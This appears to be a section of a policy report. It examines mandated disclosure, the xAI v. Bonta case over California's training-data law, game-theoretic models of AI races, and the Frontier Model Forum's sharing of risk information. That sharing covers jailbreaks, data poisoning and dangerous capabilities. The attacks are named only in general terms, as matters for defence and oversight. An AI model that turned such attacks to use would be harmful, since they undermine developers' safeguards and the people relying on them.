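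A company that improved its privacy terms would gain few customers. It has more reason to write a notice that protects it from lawsuits, which tends to make the notice longer. California required privacy disclosures without setting a standard format, and critics called the results "functionally useless".

### Two theories

Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies and found many failures, but they still think disclosure can work if it fits into decisions people already make. For example, diners see a restaurant's grade at the door, when they are deciding whether to go in. The owner already tracks sales, so he can notice if a B grade drives customers away.

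The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that it usually fails because people receive far more information than they can understand or use.

Both supporters and critics of mandatory disclosure have cited the Los Angeles restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues point out that Fung, Graham and Weil presented restaurant grades as a model of good disclosure based only on the Los Angeles evidence. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as an effective example of simplicity, though they later expressed doubts about the fall in illness.

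The re-analysis weakens the first theory without confirming the second. Diners apparently read the cards, and owners responded, as Fung, Graham and Weil would expect, but a better grade didn't reliably mean safer food. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were right to be sceptical, although too much information didn't cause the failure.

The pollution inventory fits Fung, Graham and Weil's theory better. Few people consult a chemical database before buying a house, but a factory manager who has to publish an embarrassing pollution total may decide to reduce it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about ordinary readers, so it has less force when the company itself responds to the figures.

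Mortgage forms and privacy notices best support Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that mandated disclosure generally fails to improve people's decisions. Food labels are a mixed case because shoppers can use them at the shelf but can't be sure they are accurate.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the typical disclosure rule well, while Fung, Graham and Weil explain the exceptions better. But the latter's theory can be too hard to disprove, because after a rule fails, it is easy to decide that it didn't fit people's decisions. King County is a fairer test. Officials there developed the signs with focus groups in several languages and placed them where diners would see them, but the trial found no gain in health.

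### What successful disclosure needs

Disclosure seems most likely to change behaviour when the measure is simple and comparable, the audience has a choice, someone independent does the measuring, and the company fears a bad result.

| | Simple and comparable? | Does the audience have a choice? | Independent measurement? | Does the company fear the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes, but inspectors became lenient | Yes |
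| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly, since chemicals differ in toxicity | Rarely, for people who live nearby | Rarely | Often |
| Food labels | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Privacy notices | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Restaurant grades come closest to meeting all four conditions, and even they don't seem to have reduced illness. The measure also has to track the harm closely enough that a company can't improve its score without reducing it. Ho and colleagues, for example, cite research concluding that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because hospitals became choosier about which patients to treat. Leslie similarly said that health insurers might chase the best grade even if it used the wrong criteria (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

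Parameter counts do badly by these standards. They are simple but hard to compare across architectures, and outsiders can't check the count for a closed model. Developers also have little to fear from publishing a large number, and some might advertise it. If customers started to avoid large models, developers could prune their models.

Training compute is more useful, but mainly as a trigger for regulation. Customers have no reason to choose a model because it took less compute to train, but a developer may care a great deal about staying below a legal threshold, just as restaurants cared about reaching a score of 90. The Los Angeles scores at least came from county inspectors, whereas an AI developer usually calculates its own compute figure. The law could require the developer's chip supplier to check it.

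Developers fear what their training-data summaries could reveal, but the summaries meet none of the other conditions. Without independent checks, that fear mostly gives companies a reason to be vague, as the leading developers have been.

### Would expert readers do better?

Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that the right audience for these figures is regulators, insurers and researchers, who can understand technical documents that would baffle ordinary customers. A privacy notice that no customer reads can still be useful, because the US government has sued companies for breaking the promises in their notices.

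This is the best argument for disclosing model properties, but expertise alone isn't enough. The Los Angeles health department had inspected restaurants for years before hidden-camera footage caused a scandal. The FDA has plenty of scientists, and it still stopped taking random samples of food. Shen and colleagues doubt that agencies with few AI experts could verify developers' claims about their data. As well as the figures, a regulator needs staff, legal powers and the willingness to use them.

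Insurers have a stronger motive, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they normally set prices using past claims, and they would learn little from a parameter count about how often a model causes losses. They would learn more from incident records, details of the safeguards, and information about how customers use the model.

Researchers can expose bad data if they have independent data to compare it with. Marchi and Hamilton used air monitors, and Ho and colleagues used hospital records. Even so, no one published a re-examination of the Los Angeles finding for more than fifteen years, partly because hospital data are hard to obtain.

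For AI, the closest equivalents would be outside tests of models and reliable records of incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a similar "trust but verify" approach, which combines published information with independent checks. Without those checks, a researcher may understand a developer's compute figure or data summary and still not know whether it is true.

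## What are the legal and commercial objections to compulsory disclosure?

The main legal test of AI disclosure rules in the United States is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, its law on training-data summaries. xAI has lost so far, but an appeals court is still considering the case. Commercial objections have some force against detailed public disclosure, but much less against confidential filing with a regulator.

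xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short statement about its training data the next day. It says that the statement reveals no trade secrets but that California might find it inadequate. The dispute is therefore largely about details that the state has not yet demanded.

The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles denied the request on 4 March 2026.

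### The trade-secret claim

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Trade secrets have counted as property for this purpose since a 1984 Supreme Court decision (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

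xAI claims secrets in the sources of its data, the amount it uses and its methods of cleaning it. It argues first that AB 2013 takes them outright, much as a government takes land to build a road, because a published secret is no longer a secret. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument over trade secrets.

The company's second, more conventional argument is that a rule can amount to a taking if it damages property badly enough. Courts weigh the owner's financial loss, the rule's purpose, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the rule. xAI started developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. Hattingh replies that California already required companies to disclose such things as the chemicals in cleaning products, so a new industry had little reason to expect an exemption.

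xAI's best precedent is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court found that a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients was a taking. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. A developer could say that it filters its data, as Hattingh points out, without explaining the clever method it uses to do so.

Judge Bernal didn't have to weigh most of this, because xAI hadn't said what its secrets were. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI's complaint admitted that many developers' datasets overlap, but didn't allege that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may do better with specific evidence.

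### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Whether a disclosure rule survives depends heavily on which test a court applies:

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*Zauderer*) | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The rule is justified and not unduly burdensome |
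| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that California favours some viewpoints, because the law exempts models for security, aircraft and national defence, and that lawmakers hoped to influence what models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. The remark about bias that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator.

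The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. In his example, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a customer might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. He was tempted by the lenient *Zauderer* test but chose the intermediate one, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under the intermediate test, but that wasn't enough for an injunction.

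The statements that OpenAI and Google have posted are probably too general to answer the customer's question in the medical example.

### The vagueness claim

A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages, and that the law does not define "dataset". Bernal replied that the law lists the topics to cover, and that the company had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He did not decide whether developers must describe only the data they trained on or also other data they used during development.

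This claim is the least threatening to other disclosure laws, because a legislature could fix the problem by defining a law's terms or providing a standard form, as the EU has done.

The March ruling did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional, whether any of xAI's data is a trade secret, or how much detail California can demand. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case during the appeal.

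### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by early December.

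The appeal concerns only the injunction, but the legal test the judges choose could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. He, California and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) all favour the lenient test, since even the intermediate test would give companies more grounds to sue and delay new rules.

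A decision from the same court nine days before the hearing may be the best guide. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two Californian laws on climate disclosure. As WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains, a divided panel treated the required disclosures differently:

- Emissions from a company's own operations, and from the energy it buys, are facts about its business. The panel applied the intermediate test and thought this rule would probably pass.
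- Emissions by suppliers and customers concern other people's conduct. The panel applied strict scrutiny and thought this rule would probably fail.
- Reports on the financial risks of climate change call for subjective judgements. These also faced strict scrutiny and would probably fail.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that the risk reports dealt with a politically contested subject and required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation.

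Disclosing a parameter count, a compute figure or a list of datasets looks most like reporting a company's own emissions, while a developer's forecast of how its model might cause a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk report. If courts extend this reasoning to AI, the facts least useful for judging danger will be the easiest to require. Requiring developers to disclose test results and past incidents should be easier to defend than requiring forecasts, because those are facts too.

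The climate decision probably weakens xAI's case for strict scrutiny, but California could still lose. The panel relied partly on studies finding that compulsory reporting had cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. There seems to be no comparable evidence that training-data summaries change what customers or developers do. The climate ruling is also preliminary, and the panel did not decide whether the lenient test could apply.

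### What disclosure could cost a developer

The most obvious commercial objection is that rivals could use the disclosed information to compete with the developer. xAI gives the example of legal data. Any developer might collect judgments from court websites, but one might also find a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia. If that developer had to name the source, its rivals could collect the same material.

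If a developer must disclose a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, a rival can judge whether a good result came from a bigger run or a better method, which could save the rival some expensive experiments. xAI argues that customers mostly care how well the finished model performs, and that test results would be more useful to them than these training details.

According to *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026), xAI compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the training data summaries it requires to an ingredient label. The label is the better comparison for a broad summary, since a label omits the quantities and the method. The comparison is weaker if a summary names an unusual source, because that name alone could be worth a lot to a competitor.

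Disclosure can also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, and American judges haven't agreed on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors who had lost on that question against Meta asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings. A developer that admits using a large collection of books can't yet know how much it may have to pay as a result.

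Incomplete disclosure can also cause trouble in court. In another case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The risk of copyright lawsuits is a weak reason for secrecy, since a copyright owner with a good claim shouldn't lose it because the developer hid the evidence. The stronger concern is that if disclosure is voluntary or the rules go unenforced, the most candid company will attract the most lawsuits and its competitors will learn to disclose less.

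Another objection, which Perault makes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *AI Model Facts*, is that compulsory disclosure puts small firms at a disadvantage. A company that faces penalties for mistakes needs lawyers and staff to check its disclosures, and much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size. If compliance cost $200,000 a year, it would take 10% of a start-up's $2 million budget but only 0.002% of a $10 billion one. Different rules in each state would raise the cost further. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it has a direct interest in keeping their costs down, but fixed costs do favour large companies.

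Those costs may not be very high, since small teams wrote some of the best EU training-data summaries. But those teams release their models openly and have fewer secrets to protect, so their summaries may have been unusually easy to write.

Perault would replace most disclosure rules with a short fact sheet listing details such as the model's release date, its knowledge cutoff, the languages it supports, where the company is based and perhaps its scores on standard tests. Only developers of base models would have to publish one; start-ups that adapt those models would be exempt. The sheet would be cheap to produce and useful to customers, but apart from the test scores it would contain almost nothing to help a regulator judge the model's dangers.

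### The price of softening a disclosure

Lawmakers can answer each objection by requiring less disclosure, but each concession removes information that somebody could have used. They can accept general summaries, let companies redact secrets, or exempt small firms, though AB 2013 has no such exemption.

In the legal-data example, rivals and the owners of legal websites would learn nothing from the description "publicly available data". Both would get a hint from "court records and legal websites". If the developer named Justia and the dates of collection, the site's owner would learn what it wanted to know, but rivals would also learn exactly where to look.

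Redaction also keeps readers from knowing whether a blacked-out passage hides a valuable secret or an embarrassing one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt trade secrets, which Hattingh thinks makes the laws easier to defend in court but creates new problems. An exemption for small firms is easier to police, but it could leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

The same trade-off weakens California's position in court. The state defends AB 2013 against the trade-secret claim by stressing that the summaries are general. But the more general they are, the harder it is to show that they help consumers, and Bernal said that further evidence might show they are of limited use.

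### Public disclosure or confidential filing?

Filing details with a regulator avoids some of this trade-off, because officials can see exact figures that competitors can't.

| | Public disclosure | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Ends any trade secret it reveals, and gives copyright owners evidence | Can preserve trade secrets, but free-speech limits still apply |
| Leak risk | Rivals can read everything | Hackers or officials could expose the filing |
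| Usefulness | Anyone can use it, but developers have reasons to be vague | Officials can get precise answers, but outsiders can't use or check them |

Keeping disclosures confidential would remove most of the trade-secret objection. xAI objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. It also cites court orders protecting AI training data in other lawsuits as proof that the information is valuable, but those orders also suggest that outsiders can examine such data under strict conditions without revealing it to competitors.

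A company can still object to a confidential filing on free-speech grounds. Perault points to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment limits what the government can require companies to tell it, even if the public never sees the information. That case concerned assessments of whether online services might harm children, which the court considered highly subjective. A requirement to report a compute figure should be easier to defend because the figure is less subjective.

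Leaks are a more serious worry, because an agency that held every leading developer's training details would attract spies and thieves. The EU reduces the danger by leaving most documentation with the developer until the AI Office needs it. An American law could do the same, and could provide that public-records requests don't cover the information officials collect.

A precise filing that competent officials read is more useful for judging catastrophic risk than a vague public page, but it does little for anyone else. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* points out that businesses using AI hiring tools already face lawsuits and can't assess their own legal exposure without some transparency. Hattingh adds that outsiders could use facts about training data to look for signs that someone had planted harmful material in it.

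Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell whether a regulator is doing its job. A short public summary of each filing would help, as would regularly published figures on how often officials asked for information and what they did with it.

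## Does knowing more about rivals make an AI race safer?

Telling AI developers more about each other's capabilities can make a race between them safer or more dangerous. It tends to help when luck plays a large part in who wins, and to make things worse when the rivals are close and a small lead decides the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, which are better at showing how this could happen than at predicting what companies will do.

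### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model, in which several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. It has five parts:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
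- Safety, s, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

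Each team chooses the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others are doing.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.5. The other team could then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where overtaking it is no longer worthwhile because it scores 0.8 and the other team could only tie by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

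In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety to 0.4 and lower the chance of disaster to 60%. The second team could still overtake the leader, but by doing so it would have at most a 20% chance of success. Because it now values a rival's success at half its own, a 40% chance that the leader succeeds is worth just as much to it.

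### Why knowledge can add danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
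| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes big risks, while a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A reckless winner is therefore likely only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ rises. When everyone's capability is known, even two very strong teams will cut their precautions if they are nearly level. Close races also become rarer as µ rises, but much more slowly.

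The last row is an exception. When skill counts for little, most teams are weak enough to take risks if they know only their own capability, and learning the size of the gap can lead some of them to take fewer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when both enmity and µ are low, and to keep it secret when either is high.

The safest column, total ignorance, is of little practical use because a government can't make developers forget how good their models are. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

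### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. Their competitors are two countries developing a dangerous military technology, and the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is the leader's advantage after subtracting safety from capability, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small advantage wins it. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

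Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they cut their precautions drastically if they learn that they are close. In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the second effect outweighs the first when m is above about 6. Below that, the race is safer when everyone's capability is known than when each side knows only its own.

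The two models give different results because they differ in what a team gains by cutting corners. If the top score always wins, a team that is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly. If luck also matters, the same cut improves its odds only slightly, so two close rivals both keep more of their precautions. Luck restrains rivals less when they can't see each other, because most of the risk in that case comes from teams that know they are weak.

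Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions matter. This version fits AI better, since several companies now build models that could do serious harm. Danger is higher in this version whatever the rivals know, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

The paper illustrates the two effects with the Cold War. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were narrowly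 behind, and they sped up. These cases fit the model because they were chosen to illustrate it, and the two countries had many other reasons to compete.

It is also uncertain whether a competitor that learns it is behind will give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a lagging country won't use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. People in a laboratory game seem to be less patient. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also had a larger immediate payoff, but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying.

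In a game with 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned either test in advance, and the results did not support the predictions they had registered about risk levels and attitudes to risk. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too.

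### What a compute figure tells rivals

Whether developers should know more about each other therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high in the final stages of a race. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, a view that favoured openness.

That estimate now looks far too slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and sees this work from the inside, writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its own successors. If a small lead now helps a company build the next model sooner, the race has probably become more decisive, and more dangerous when close rivals know how close they are.

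Publishing the amount of compute used to train a model already on the market would tell rivals little about its capabilities, because they can test it themselves. They would learn how efficiently the developer trained it, which gives some indication of future competition, since a company that matched its rivals with a tenth of the compute may soon pull ahead. Apart from this, the main drawback of publication is that it exposes trade secrets.

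Rivals would learn more from a figure for a model still in training, because they can't test that model. If they learned of a training run ten times larger than any before, a distant competitor could give up, or a close one could skip some safety tests. If no one checked its claims, a developer might also exaggerate its plans to discourage competitors, as Khrushchev did.

The racing objection is therefore strongest against early public disclosure. It hardly applies to the EU's notice of a very large training run, which developers give to the Commission in confidence.

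Even perfect knowledge of rivals would address only some of the reasons for racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the wish to win from two other pressures: companies care less about the distant future, and they don't bear all of the harm their risks could cause. These pressures would give even a company with no close rival reasons to go too fast.

### Does cheaper safety reduce risk?

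A shared warning or safeguard affects the race differently. It says little about who is ahead, but it can make safety cheaper.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shared safeguard makes the race safer if it reduces how much speed teams lose by adding safety. For example, if the two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and the safeguard halves the speed lost per unit of safety, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 without giving up any more speed than before. The chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 60%.

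But danger in that model depends only on precautions, and a real developer could use a safeguard to justify building or releasing something more powerful. Suppose a company can choose between two releases, and a disaster would wipe out its profit:

| | Profit without a disaster | Risk before the safeguard | Expected profit before | Risk after | Expected profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious release | $60 million | 10% | $54 million | 5% | $57 million |
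| Fast release | $80 million | 40% | $48 million | 20% | $64 million |

Before the safeguard, the cautious release is more profitable. The safeguard halves the risk of both releases, which makes the fast one more profitable, so the company switches and the actual risk doubles from 10% to 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a safeguard that works can leave everyone in more danger.

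GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore this problem. Its scenario is a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safe at little cost and that every relevant company and government hears about. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough by itself.

Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect. In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), lower computing prices make evenly matched competitors less safe if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can also reduce safety.

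How much a developer speeds up after others share safety information probably depends on what they shared. A fix for one jailbreak is unlikely to change anyone's release plans, but a general method for controlling models might, because companies could use it to justify a much bigger jump in capability. Warnings may be safer to share than safeguards in this respect, since a warning can show developers that a risk is greater than they thought.

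*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of cheaper safety. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when the best model is beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing together only as fast as safety research does.

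In the simplest version, the danger is a constant rate, λ, whenever the best model is ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on two cut-offs:

- Pacing can last only if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both firms racing is stable only if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. For example, when α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. A λ of 0.3 is below both, so pacing collapses. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The same λ is then above both, so pacing can last and mutual racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

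Sharing safeguards could encourage restraint if it speeds up safety research for everyone, but it wouldn't guarantee restraint. When the danger starts at zero and grows as firms get further ahead, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves at almost full speed.

### Could disclosure make a slowdown possible?

Developers may also need information about each other to slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September he publicly called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

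The difficulty is that companies can't see each other's unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which rivals discover a firm's progress only when it deploys a model. If that takes six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that secretly breaks the agreement gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. How much this matters depends on the danger:

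| Danger | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|
| Low | No, however quickly rivals find out |
| Intermediate | Only if they find out soon enough |
| High | Yes, even if they find out late |

The middle case is thus the only one where transparency determines whether restraint is possible. Even there, transparency doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is also a stable outcome.

Faster detection can sometimes make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* covers firms that can stop for good but aren't sure their rivals ever would. If news travels slowly, a firm may be willing to stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that its rival has stopped would prolong the risk of disaster. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so both firms may wait and neither stops. But if news travels very fast, a firm can stop first and expect a sensible rival to follow almost at once. In one numerical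 example, the firms can agree to stop if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, always race to disaster if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, and are again likely to stop if it takes less than that.

Amodei proposes that each leading developer give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh expect such evaluators to make pacing easier by shortening the delay before rivals learn of a breach.

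Evaluators could announce only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, without publishing its compute figures or revealing how close its rivals were. This would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The evaluators would still need to see the compute figures, along with test results for unreleased models, because a company could speed up by improving its methods without using more compute. They couldn't rely on a parameter count published at release, which would come too late.

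## How do developers share information about risks, and does it work?

Six large American AI companies have agreed to warn each other about dangers in their models, and they report that this has made the models safer. Outsiders have almost no evidence to check that claim. The companies have a strong incentive to share some information, such as the methods that criminals and copycats use against them, but a much weaker incentive to share findings that make them look bad. Older schemes in cybersecurity and aviation address this problem partly through legal protection and government involvement, which AI developers largely lack.

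### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. All six signed the agreement in March 2025. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what competitors could safely tell each other. They settled on three categories:

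| Category | Examples | What another member could do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data | Try the attack on its own models and block it |
| Threats | Signs of who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how | Watch for the same people and methods |
| Capabilities of concern | The ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously | Test its own models for the same ability |

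The agreement covers large-scale dangers, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A finding that a chatbot encourages some users' delusions would probably fall outside it.

Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement in which it alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. Members now exchange unpublished material through a confidential system that the Forum built. They take part voluntarily, and the Forum hasn't said whether they aim to share findings within a set time.

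The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, which it listed in May 2026. For example, a company could turn a jailbreak shared by a rival into training examples that teach its own model to resist the attack, but it couldn't use the same material to build a better product.

The restriction on permitted uses matters most for capabilities of concern. A warning that a model can now break into computer networks unaided also reveals to competitors how capable the model is, which could tempt a close rival to cut corners. Even with the restriction, the rival's managers will still know what they learned from the warning.

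### What the members have shared

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared safety protocols as well as jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a student or an attacker, such as questions about viruses or software flaws. The guidance covers what a model should answer and includes test datasets. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

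These claims are plausible, but the Forum publishes no counts, timings or failures, so a reader of its update can't tell whether members shared five jailbreaks in a year or five thousand. An outsider would want to know how many warnings each company sent, how soon after discovery it sent them, and how often the recipients fixed something as a result. They would also want to know whether a member had ever kept quiet about a flaw that later hurt another member. Such totals would be of little use to an attacker. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists documents up to the end of July 2026, has no account of the results more recent than that update.

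Another weakness is that xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum, even though a jailbreak that works on a member's model may well work on theirs. The Forum plans a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but was still working on this in May. Each new participant increases the chance of a leak, and admitting Chinese companies would be particularly awkward because members suspect some of them of copying their models.

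Even perfect sharing of risk information would help less with openly released models, because a developer can't fix a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded.

Dealing with a danger also takes more than passing on a warning. Alongside information sharing and incident reporting, the Forum's May brief describes a third activity, incident response, which means containing a problem, fixing it and recovering from it. Suppose criminals use a new jailbreak to get a model to help them break into a hospital's computers. The developer responds by closing their accounts and repairing the safeguard. It reports the incident if the law requires it to, and shares the jailbreak so that other developers can block it too.

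The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to a legal duty to report. It would therefore have companies share near misses and early warning signs mostly through voluntary channels. That would encourage companies to be frank with each other, but it would also suit the Forum's members, because authorities might not hear about the near misses.

### Testing each other's models

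Developers can also test each other's models for flaws. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3.

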